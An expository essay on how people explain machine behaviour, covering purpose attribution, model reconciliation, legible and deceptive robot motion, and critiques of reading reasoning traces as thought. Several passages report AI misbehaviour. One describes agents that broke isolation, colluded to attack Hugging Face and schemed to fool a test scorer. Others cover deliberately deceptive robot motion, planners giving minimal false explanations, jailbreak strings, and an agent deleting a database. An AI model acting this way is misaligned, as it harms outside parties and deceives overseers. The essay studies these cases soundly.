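*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025) tests whether people explain machines by their purposes. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues made 14 short overhead animations of traffic, each with one car in blue. In one, the blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child then appears from behind a truck.

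Each of 54 Americans watched seven animations and learned where the blue car was heading. They then wrote four answers about each one:

- a plain description of what the car did
- why it took those actions over others to reach its goal
- how the scene influenced it to take them
- what changes to the scene would have made it act differently

Half the writers read that the car was self-driving, and the others read only that it was a car.

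Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) mentioned the car's purposes, though nobody had asked for them. This count is rough because it comes from a search for phrases such as "in order to", "wait to" and "have to", and a writer who says a car had to stop may not have a purpose in mind.

Another 382 people rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. Each judged 13 explanations of one animation, and Gyevnar and colleagues combined the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one quality score. People gave higher scores to explanations they thought addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. That judgment predicted the scores better than whether an explanation mentioned other road users, or the road layout and traffic laws.

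But asking writers for purposes did not produce better explanations than asking them for influences. Both kinds scored slightly higher (by 0.09 and 0.10) than the answers about changes to the scene. Most writers mixed the kinds anyway, and 73% of the rated explanations contained at least two.

The answers about changes to the scene may have scored lowest because that question was not a request for an explanation. "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" gives a cause. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" is also a counterfactual, and it gives the car's purpose, but the question was not worded to elicit that kind of answer. In simpler cases people have preferred counterfactuals. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne in which a program judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and participants were more satisfied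 with "if the person had drunk 3 units" than with a plain statement of the cause.

Explanations of the self-driving car mentioned purposes about as much as explanations of the ordinary one, and scored about as well. This supports de Graaf and Malle's prediction about how people explain machines. It is weaker evidence of what people want to hear, because the raters' questions always called the car self-driving, even when the writer was explaining the ordinary one.

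The study does not test the two things a designer most needs to know: whether explanations that mention purposes are faithful to the driving software, and whether they help people predict a car, as Dennett's justification requires. There was no driving software, because the researchers animated the cars themselves. High ratings are not enough to show that an explanation helps, since Buçinca's participants preferred the explanation that helped them less.

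### What an explanation has to contain

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, try to work out what an explanation in familiar terms needs to include. They define a successful explanation as one that leaves the reader with a coherent mental model, one that the machine's later behaviour does not contradict. They consider faithfulness useful but not necessary. They argue that completely faithful explanations that people can also read are probably out of reach, and that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee of correctness.

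The explanation should also be complete, meaning that it covers each kind of thing people look for when they explain behaviour. One example of behaviour to explain is a self-driving car driving into a wall.

| What the explanation covers | In the crash |
|---|---|
| How the machine represented the situation | It took the speed limit to be 50 km/h |
| What caused it to do so | Debris on the camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign |
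| What else affected the outcome | A bump it could not detect threw it off the road |
| What would have happened otherwise | With a clean camera, it would have read the sign correctly |

Readers fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions. Suppose a tool reports that an image classifier called a cat a carnivore because it detected whiskers. Most readers will assume that the classifier detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for them. Those readers will be surprised when it calls a sheep in long grass a carnivore. The tool reported how the classifier represented the picture but not what caused that representation.

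This kind of completeness is compatible with Miller's finding that people want only a few causes, since the whole account of the crash takes three or four sentences. Jacovi and colleagues also want explanations to be interactive. When the machine does something that contradicts the reader's mental model, the reader asks again and revises the model, until no more contradictions appear.

A reader may stop finding contradictions only because he has stopped looking. Jacovi and colleagues accept that the search has to end somewhere, and leave it to society or regulators to decide how long it should last. If an agent behaves as a person would in 80 cases out of 100, a reader who checks five cases at random has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the other 20. If he sees none, he will think his mental model is perfectly coherent.

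### How much simplification is safe

An explanation in familiar terms nearly always simplifies. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of simplifying. The explanation can be less sound, meaning that what it includes is less true of the system, or less complete, meaning that it leaves parts of the system out.

The researchers gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each, with printed sheets explaining them. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest sheets showed a sample of these trees. Less sound sheets showed a single tree that imitated all 100, and the least sound showed a single feature. To vary completeness, they changed how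 many similar listeners the sheets showed, and added or removed a confidence score and a flow chart of the whole process.

The people whose sheets were both the soundest and the most complete got three of the four highest scores for their mental models. People with sound but incomplete sheets got some of the lowest scores. They pored over the complicated trees and had more unanswered questions. People with complete but unsound sheets had the second-highest average score and thought the explanations were well worth the effort, but this group also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One person in the group said, after loudness kept appearing on their sheets, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

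Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to provide explanations that are both sound and complete, and to give up soundness first if users won't read them. The study had only four or five people in each group, so it is weak evidence for this advice. The scoring may also have favoured completeness, because it subtracted people's incorrect statements from their correct ones, and those who had seen the flow chart had more correct things to say.

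The users who lost trust were partly right, since their sheets were the least accurate. An inaccurate explanation that nobody recognized as inaccurate would be more dangerous, and a fluent account of an agent's goals could easily be one. The study can't show how much human terms add to that risk, because even the most accurate sheets used phrases like "the computer thinks that you'll like".

### When people expect the machine to think as they do

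All 17 participants assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though each had a sheet listing everything it used. This habit underlies the main objection to the first view. If people assume a machine reasons as they would, explaining it in human terms may encourage the mistake.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) put the assumption into a formula and tested it. Participants saw 89 photographs, each with two possible labels, and were asked which label an image classifier had chosen. The classifier had labelled only 30 correctly, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, while another 46 also saw saliency maps of the areas that had most affected the classifier.

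Without the maps, people expected the classifier to choose the correct label in 73% of their predictions, but it had done so for only 34% of the photographs. The maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made predictions worse.

Yang and colleagues also asked other people to circle the parts of each photograph that mattered for each label. In their theory, someone who sees a saliency map compares it with the areas he would have pointed to himself. For two labels A and B, their equations reduce to:

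odds of A with the map = odds of A without it × exp[λ(similarity to A − similarity to B)]

Here "similarity to A" is how closely the map matches the areas people circled for label A, and λ is a number fitted to the data that sets how strongly people react to a match. Suppose a photograph could be labelled "toaster" or "quill", and people favour "toaster" by three to one before they see the map. If the map matches the areas circled for "quill" so much better than those circled for "toaster" that the last term favours "quill" by nine to one, people will then favour "quill" by three to one. Across the 89 photographs, the formula's predictions of how well people would do correlated at 0.86 with how well they did.

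The 73% figure is limited evidence that people expect a classifier to think as they do, because people who only expect it to be accurate would also predict the correct label. The comparison with the circled areas is better evidence because it shows people judging the machine's explanation against one a person would give.

People probably treat sentences the same way, though this experiment did not test sentences. Suppose an agent reports that it deleted a file because the file was empty. A reader who would say that only after opening the file will assume the agent opened it.

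Those who hold the first view can reply that people make such assumptions whatever form an explanation takes. The saliency maps contained no words about beliefs or goals, and people still compared them with their own reasons. If a message leaves out the word "believes", readers will still interpret it from their own experience. Jacovi and colleagues suggest dealing with this habit by designing the machine to fit what people expect, telling people accurately what it can do, or convincing them that it has no mind. The maps also helped most where people's assumptions had misled them, so an explanation can correct the habit.

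The reply is right about the habit, but a sentence may correct it less well than a map does. A map with a bright patch over the quill shows the reader that the classifier was not using the toaster. The sentence "The file was empty" does not show him how the agent's checks differed from his own, because a careful colleague would use the same words. Designers would have to add that difference, and model reconciliation is one approach to identifying it for each listener.

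### Describing agents by their motives

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), are largely about what the agents believed and wanted. They wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test, and less by stealing the answers.

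This language explains why the agents spent days on schemes to fool the scorer, even though they had worked out answers it would have accepted within hours. According to METR, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who knew only how the scorer worked would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop, but could have predicted that they would carry on if told about their false belief. This is the kind of advantage Dennett had in mind.

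Motives also matter for prevention. Guarding the answers better might have stopped the agents if they had mainly wanted the answers, but it might have made little difference if they mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked.

The motives in such an explanation may be wrong. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his own summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the three investigators took the agents' reasons for joining the attack from reasoning traces, which can leave out things that influenced an agent. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, and left much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Both accounts use cautious verbs, as when Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

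A year earlier, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had warned against describing AI systems in this way. They criticised research that claims to show AI systems scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people do not want them to have, and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people took it as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the animal.

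Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to rule out simpler explanations first. In one study of models playing chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though the moves could just have been bad. In a separate study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models can tell when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

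They accept that mental language can be part of a reasonable description, but before calling something deception, they want evidence that the system represented the truth accurately while giving out false information. METR's claim about the scorer meets this standard fairly well, because the belief fits both what hundreds of agents did over several days and what their traces contain. METR also writes that agents often "expressed great excitement" on finding the others. The evidence it quotes is an exclamation in a trace, and nothing else in its account depends on it, so the excitement is more like the panic of Lemkin's agent.

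A simpler explanation of the attack may still be right. One of the investigators wrote about the attack on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a commenter on a forum copy of the post suggested that the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation requires fewer assumptions, but it still involves attributing a goal to the system. The two explanations differ in which goals and beliefs they take the evidence to support, and the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues call for would help decide between them.

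Their caution also has a drawback, because investigators who say nothing about motives until someone has run controlled experiments have little to offer the people who must secure the next test. Summerfield and colleagues concede that early, less rigorous reports are sometimes warranted because AI changes so fast.

Talk of motives can also shift blame. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe its car's intentions after an accident to draw attention away from the people who designed it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those given tasks that nobody had realised were impossible. The impossible tasks and the agents' training both belong to what Malle called the causal history of their reasons. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to ask both how an agent's reasoning developed and whether particular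 training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

### What the law requires

European law already requires companies to explain some automated decisions in terms people can follow. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated them a poor risk.

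The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

So the Court requires explanations to be legible, but it also requires more faithfulness than Jacovi and colleagues do. If a bank refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode, it could not satisfy the Court with a printout of every multiplication, which she could not follow, or with a readable letter that falsely blamed her surname. The ruling does not require explanations to mention beliefs or goals. The bank could truthfully say "We wanted to limit our losses", but that would not tell the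 applicant how her data led to the refusal.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This resembles the kind of answer Gyevnar's raters liked least, but it is better suited to explaining a credit decision than to explaining why a car braked. It shows the applicant which facts to correct or change, and an authority with access to the program can check it by rerunning the program on the altered data.

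## Fitting a message to the listener's beliefs, and how this can deceive

People who explain something to a friend usually leave out what she already knows and correct what she has got wrong. A machine can do the same if its program includes some representation of her beliefs. Researchers in robotics and automated planning have developed methods for calculating what a machine should say, and how it should move, based on what a person believes. In both cases, a small change to the method makes it mislead people instead of informing them.

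### Correcting what the listener believes

A planning program searches for the series of actions that reaches a goal with the lowest total cost. It uses a model that lists the starting facts, the goal and the available actions, with each action's cost, preconditions and effects. Older planners justified a plan by this model alone. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows the model, but not someone who has a different idea of how the machine works.

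They therefore use two models. Mᴿ is the robot's own model, and Mᴴ is the person's version of it. A plan π needs explaining when it is the best plan in Mᴿ but not in Mᴴ:

cost of π in Mᴿ = lowest possible cost in Mᴿ

cost of π in Mᴴ > lowest possible cost in Mᴴ

An explanation is a set of corrections to Mᴴ. It is complete if π becomes the best plan in the corrected model, so the person can no longer think of a better one. This is much narrower than completeness in Jacovi's or Kulesza's sense, since a complete explanation here may leave out nearly everything about the robot. A minimal explanation is the smallest complete one. Chakraborti and colleagues call the process model reconciliation.

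Suppose a delivery robot takes 12 steps to reach a storeroom. The person watching expected 8, by a direct route through a hall, but the robot has found the hall door locked. When she hears "The door is locked", she removes the 8-step route from her model, and the 12-step route becomes the best she can find. The explanation is complete, and it is also minimal because it makes only one correction. It is contrastive and selective, as Miller said explanations should be. The empirical study *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) attributes the contrast to the requirement that the plan be the best one, and the selectivity to the small number of corrections.

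"The hall is flooded" would work just as well, since it is also a single correction that leaves the 12-step route as the best one. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), defines an explanation as a model update after which the robot's best plan is also best in the person's model. That condition alone does not distinguish the locked-door explanation from the flood explanation.

Chakraborti and colleagues exclude the flood with a separate rule that every correction must bring Mᴴ closer to Mᴿ, so the robot may add a fact to the person's model only if that fact is in its own. They point out that without this rule a planner could give explanations "that it knows are not true".

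The rule ensures that the robot says only what it believes, but those beliefs can be wrong. If a faulty sensor has recorded a stiff door as locked, the robot can say "The door is locked" without breaking the rule. The rule is also much easier to enforce on a planner than on a language model, because a program can look up each of the planner's statements in a list, but a language model has no comparable list of what led to its answer. If a company trains a language model on whether readers accept its explanations, it rewards something like the completeness condition and leaves out the rule about truth.

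### What a short true explanation leaves out

Suppose the hall also contains two stairs, which the robot cannot climb, and the person doesn't know this. The explanation "The door is locked" is still true, complete and minimal. She unlocks the door, tells a colleague to wait at the far end of the hall, and sends the robot off with the next load. The robot takes the 12-step route again because of the stairs, so the colleague waits in vain.

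"The robot can't climb stairs" would have been just as short and much more useful. But the method counts only the corrections needed to explain the current plan, so it doesn't favor the one about stairs. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there may be several minimal explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest giving some corrections priority, but the designer then has to guess which false beliefs will matter later.

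One example involves a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A single action, "tuck", does both. Someone who doesn't know this watches the robot pick up a block, tuck, move and put the block down, and sees no reason for the tucking. The minimal explanation is that the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves.

Later she learns that the torso must be down as well. This is also true, but the robot's plan now looks wrong to her because she still thinks tucking affects only the arm. She expects a separate action to lower the torso, and the robot never performed one.

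To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues define a monotonic explanation, which no further true correction can undo. They compare it with three other kinds.

| Kind of explanation | What it contains | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | Can miss a difference elsewhere that makes another plan look better |
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Can be very long |
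| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan look best | Another true fact can undo it |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that keep the plan looking best, whatever else the person learns | Usually longer, and often slow to compute |

For Fetch, the monotonic explanation has two parts: the torso must be down before the robot moves, and tucking lowers the torso. It doesn't mention that the arm must also be in. The robot has a separate "crouch" action, which lowers the torso without moving the arm. Someone who has heard only the monotonic explanation could reasonably make the robot crouch and then drive it with its arm stretched out, which might make it fall over. The explanation keeps her from misunderstanding the plan she asked about, but she may still be wrong about how to drive the robot herself.

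Chakraborti and colleagues tested how much shorter their explanations are than a full list of the differences between the two models. They created the differences by randomly deleting parts of the human's model in standard planning problems. With ten differences, minimal explanations needed one to three corrections in problems about stacking blocks and controlling a rover, and monotonic ones needed one to five. But in delivery problems with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so they were barely shorter than the full list, if at all. The search for an explanation can also be slow. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. None of these tests involved people, so they measured the length of the explanations but not whether anyone understood them.

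### Movements that reveal a goal

People also work out what a robot is doing by watching it move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if someone who already knows the robot's goal would expect that movement, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the movement. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

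A robot arm might reach for the right-hand bottle of two that stand close together. The predictable movement is a straight line, because that is the shortest path. But the straight lines to the two bottles are nearly the same at first, so an observer can't tell which one the arm is heading for. If the arm swings out to the right, the path is longer and less expected, but the observer can tell the goal sooner.

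The calculation behind this treats the observer as someone who expects the robot to move efficiently and applies Bayes' rule. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, give it in this form:

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V(now, G)) / exp(−V(start, G))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand. C is the cost of the path so far, V(now, G) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the robot's present position, and V(start, G) is the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. Z makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1. A goal becomes more probable if the path so far would be an efficient way of reaching it.

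Suppose the two bottles are equally likely targets and have the same cost to reach from the start. Partway along the straight path, the remaining cost is 5 for the right-hand bottle and 5.5 for the left. C is the same for both, so it cancels. The odds on the right-hand bottle are exp(5.5 − 5), or about 1.65 to 1, so the observer gives that bottle a probability of 62%.

If the arm swings out to the right, the remaining costs might be 5.5 to its goal and 7.5 to the other bottle. The odds become exp(7.5 − 5.5), or about 7.4 to 1, which gives 88%. The arm is now further from its goal than it was on the straight path, but its distance from the other bottle has grown more, so the observer is surer where it is going.

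These percentages depend on how strongly observers react to wasted movement. If observers react half as strongly as the formula implies, 62% falls to 56% and 88% falls to 73%.

The formula also has no limit on exaggeration. Because the cost so far cancels, a path can be arbitrarily strange without losing any probability, as long as it makes the other goals look worse. The formula assumes that the observer must choose among the listed goals, but a real observer can also conclude that the robot is broken. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limited how far a path could stray from what people expect. In tests with novices, exaggeration made movements significantly more legible within that limit, but beyond it people became confused and much less confident about the goal. Later experiments by others have not settled how much exaggeration is best, and in one of them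 straight movements conveyed the goal better than curved ones.

### The same calculation with the wrong goal

If the arm swings out to the right and then turns back for the left-hand bottle, the observer will have been 88% sure of the wrong bottle. *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014) turns this into a method of deception. The robot picks a decoy goal and chooses the path that makes the decoy look as likely as possible along the way. The formula for the observer stays the same, and only the goal that the robot wants the observer to infer changes.

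Most people seem to deceive by exaggerating. In the fuller 2015 account, Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot on a screen. The novices exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal in 67% of cases, switched back and forth between goals in 14%, and kept the real goal ambiguous for as long as possible in about 5%. The formula shows why exaggeration works best for a single deception. An ambiguous path leaves the observer about 50% sure of the real goal, while an exaggerated one makes the observer confident in the wrong goal. When other novices watched the movements, exaggeration deceived them most, and the computed paths worked almost as well as the animator's.

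The deception worked less well when the robot had to deceive the same people repeatedly. Deception sometimes improved people's opinion of the robot, but it could also reduce their trust, especially if they thought it was deliberate. Some people's mental model of robots ruled out deliberate deception, so they found innocent explanations for what the robot had done.

Because the method calculates how misleading a path will be, a robot can also use it honestly, to check its ordinary movements for accidental deception.

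### When people accept a machine's falsehoods

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people whether such deception is ever acceptable. Participants imagined a team of two searching a building for survivors after an earthquake. Of these, 97 had a teammate whom they could mislead (a human for 49 of them, a robot for 48), and 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate.

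In one scenario, a rescuer takes a winding route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. The teammate, who has only the original floor plan, asks why. A true explanation would have to mention every heap of rubble, but the rescuer could explain the whole route by falsely saying that a certain door is blocked. If the planner drops the requirement that explanations be true, this lie is the *minimal* explanation, so the preference for short explanations, which is meant to help the listener, becomes a reason to deceive her.

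People were fairly receptive to this lie, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of it. Support disappeared when people learned that the teammate would probably find out, except among those lying to a robot.

In another scenario, the rescuer falsely reported that an area was already searched and clear, to steer the teammate elsewhere. People split into those for and those against this lie, regardless of who was lying to whom or whether the teammate would find out. In a third scenario, the rescuer said nothing but blocked the teammate's path, so that the teammate would have to unlock a door that the rescuer needed. People were ambivalent about doing this to a human teammate, but about 60% approved of doing it to a robot.

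Overall, people judged a robot that misled a human almost the same way they judged a human who did. They were more tolerant only when a robot was misled. The study therefore doesn't support giving machines special permission to lie, though its title might suggest otherwise.

Participants also judged an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route, namely that the left and right sides of the building do not connect in the upper part of the map. More than half of those with a human teammate approved and only 15% objected, and approval was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human. This matters for post-hoc explanations generally, because people who object to a false statement about the building may not mind a true one that misrepresents how the speaker reached the decision. They may be right not to mind if the teammate only needs a route,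 but someone trying to predict the robot's next decision would be worse off.

The questions made deception look better than it may be in practice. Participants were asked whether it was "fine" to give untrue information "since it achieves greater teaming performance", so they could not question whether it would. In a real building, a rescuer who wrongly believes that a door is blocked may not use it when she needs a way out. She has the same problem as the person with the stairs in the hall, except that someone gave her the false belief.

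*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the more domestic example of a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get him to eat healthily. The closest human precedent is probably the doctor who hides bad news or prescribes a placebo. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that a placebo works only while patients trust the doctor, and that this trust is likely to wear away once people know that doctors deceive them. An assistant with millions of users would have the same problem, because once they learned that it told white lies about food, they would have reason to doubt its true statements too.

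### When the machine is wrong about the listener

Both methods need a model of the listener, and in most of this work the researchers supply one. Chakraborti and colleagues admit that a robot has no direct access to Mᴴ and would have to learn it, but they assume in their calculations that it already has an accurate copy. They also assume that the person can find the best plan as well as the robot can.

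Suppose the person watching the delivery robot locked the hall door herself, but expected the robot to go through it because she thinks it can open locked doors. The robot takes the long way round and explains, "The door is locked," which she already knows. The robot judges this explanation complete because it checks it against its model of her beliefs, in which she thinks the door is open. If the robot had wrongly assumed that she already knew why it took the long way round, it would have given no explanation.

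The early work on movement assumed an observer who could see everything the robot did. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that people watch from a particular place, so a swing to the right that is obvious from the front may be hard to see from the side.

People may also have a different map from the robot's. Suppose a rescue robot is heading for an office, and its commander, outside the building, thinks it might be going to the office or the laboratory. Rubble that appears on the robot's map but not the commander's forces the robot to set off towards the laboratory, although the only clear way into the laboratory is round the other side. The invented numbers below are the lowest remaining costs before and after the robot's first three steps.

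| | On the commander's map | On the robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| To the office | 8, then 7 | 10, then 7 |
| To the laboratory | 8, then 5 | 10, then 9 |
| Probability of the office | 12% | 88% |

A robot that applied Dragan's formula to its own map would calculate that its goal was clear, but the commander would be just as confident that it was going to the laboratory. The robot would mislead the commander as if it had set out to deceive, even though no one had chosen a decoy.

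In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2021), a robot estimates what its commander thinks it is doing. It uses the commander's map to judge how clearly a route shows its purpose, and its own map to judge how much effort the route takes. In one example, it takes a harder route over some obstacles because that route stays away from the other rooms the commander might think it is heading for.

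Their program first generates up to 200 plans that reach the real goal. It translates each into the observer's model and scores how clearly the plan points to that goal after every step. It then picks the plan with the best average score, minus a penalty for length. Persiani and Hellström ran it on nine kinds of planning problem, with these average results when it chose from 200 plans:

| Penalty for length | Legibility, compared with the shortest plan | Length, compared with the shortest plan |
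|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

Legibility therefore made plans longer, and a large enough penalty removed nearly all of the legibility. In the block-stacking problems without a penalty, plans grew to about six times the shortest length, because the program could raise its score by repeating the same actions. A person watching a robot move the same blocks repeatedly might well conclude that it had broken down, much as people lost confidence when Dragan and Srinivasa exaggerated a movement too far. No people took part in these tests, and Persiani and Hellström leave studies with people to future work.

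The simulated observers also differed from the planner only in knowing less. The researchers randomly removed up to 80% of the actions and details from what the observers saw, but gave them no false beliefs like those of Kempton's householders who thought a thermostat worked like a tap. The method also requires every plan to have exactly one valid description in the observer's model. That rules out people like the second-time observer of Fetch, to whom the robot's plan looks impossible. Persiani and Hellström say that a robot may have to explain itself first in such cases, which would require model reconciliation and therefore an accurate Mᴴ.

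A machine can reduce the guesswork by letting people ask questions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If she asks "Why didn't it go through the hall?", the planner looks for the best route that does, and can report that there isn't one. Her question also reveals which route she had in mind, but not whether she thought the door was open or thought the robot could open it. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest keeping several possible versions of Mᴴ and narrowing them down through dialogue. With the locked door, the machine would need to ask only one more question, "Did you think the robot could open it?"

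## The case against presenting machine output as human reasoning

A program can check a planner's explanation against the planner's own model, but it can't look up whether a language model checked anything when it generated "Wait, let me check that". Critics want designers to stop presenting such text as reasoning.

Many researchers present machine output as human reasoning. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

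People may believe any of these things about the text:

- A trace is a complete record of how the model reached its answer.
- A trace is useful evidence of how the model reached its answer.
- A model's later account of its reasons is accurate.

Evidence against one of these beliefs can leave the others standing, and the two sides are often arguing about different ones.

### What training rewards

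Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped develop model reconciliation, is also a leading critic of calling traces "thinking". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, start from how companies train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The training goes roughly like this:

1. The model generates a trace and then an answer to a problem.
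2. A program checks the answer and ignores the trace.
3. Training adjusts the model to make sequences that end in correct answers more likely.

A trace full of mistakes gets the same reward as a flawless one if both end in the right answer. Like the apology from Lemkin's agent, a trace sounds human because the model learned from human writing. Phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute" are therefore no evidence that the steps led to the answer.

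DeepSeek's paper on R1 highlighted an "aha moment", when the model generated the word "aha" partway through a problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" may mark a sudden change inside the person, but the model's next step differs from the last only in having one more token to work from. They are right that the word can affect later steps only as part of the text. But their reply doesn't show what in the calculation made "aha" likely at that point. It may have been real progress on the problem, or only a resemblance to passages where people tend to write "aha".

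They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace works like extra text added to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that:

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Text can change a model's output without making sense to a person. For example, attackers have found strings of gibberish that bypass models' safety training.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns only raw traces. It excludes post-hoc explanations and reasoning summaries. It also excludes an agent's tool calls, which must mean something to the program that receives them. The command that deleted Lemkin's database, for example, had a definite meaning, whatever his agent generated beforehand. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that users cannot rely on a trace to mean what it appears to mean, but they do not deny that it sometimes does.

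The training argument shows that nothing guarantees valid traces, but it doesn't show that traces are usually invalid. If valid steps make correct answers more likely, then rewarding correct answers will favour valid steps too, even though nobody checks them. Finding out how often traces are valid requires checking the steps, which is hard when R1 can generate pages of rambling English for even a simple problem.

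### A log of the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided English altogether. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a log of a search through it and the resulting path. The search method, A*, gives each square n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach the square, and h(n) is an estimate of the number remaining. The search always explores the lowest-scoring square next, and the log records when the search adds each square and when it finishes with it. A program can therefore replay a model's log and catch any illegal step, such as one into a wall.

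Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the logs, so that each maze had its own correct path but a different maze's log. They trained each model on 500,000 examples and tested it on new mazes of the same kind.

| Kind of maze | Log used in training | Mazes solved | Valid logs among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
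| Cave-like, with loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like, with loops | From another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on the wrong logs solved more mazes, although none of their logs was a valid search of the given maze. A user would see an orderly search followed by a correct path, and would be wrong to think the search had found the path. But the logs did help somehow, since a model trained without them solved only 10% of the mazes.

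The researchers also gave the models further training that rewarded only correct paths. The cave model trained on correct logs went from solving 56% of its mazes to 89%, but the share of those solved mazes with valid logs fell from 81% to 43%. This supports the argument about what training rewards. On the loop-free mazes, however, the share of valid logs stayed at about 98%.

Readers may also take a long trace as a sign of hard thinking. The length of one model's traces closely tracked how long the search algorithm A* needed to solve the same mazes when they resembled those in the model's training (a rank correlation of 0.98), but not when the mazes were of an unfamiliar kind (0.02). Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model trained on complicated mazes often generated extremely long traces for grids with no walls between start and goal, and failed to solve them.

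These models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and had never processed a sentence of English. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results from a bigger pretrained model, Qwen3 8B. Some of their results are more encouraging for people who read traces. When the model trained on correct logs solved a loop-free maze, its log was valid at every step 97.7% of the time. In a smaller experiment, this share fell to 52% on the hardest problems, which needed longer logs than any in training. The experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but not how often this happens in models trained on human language.

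### What traces leave out

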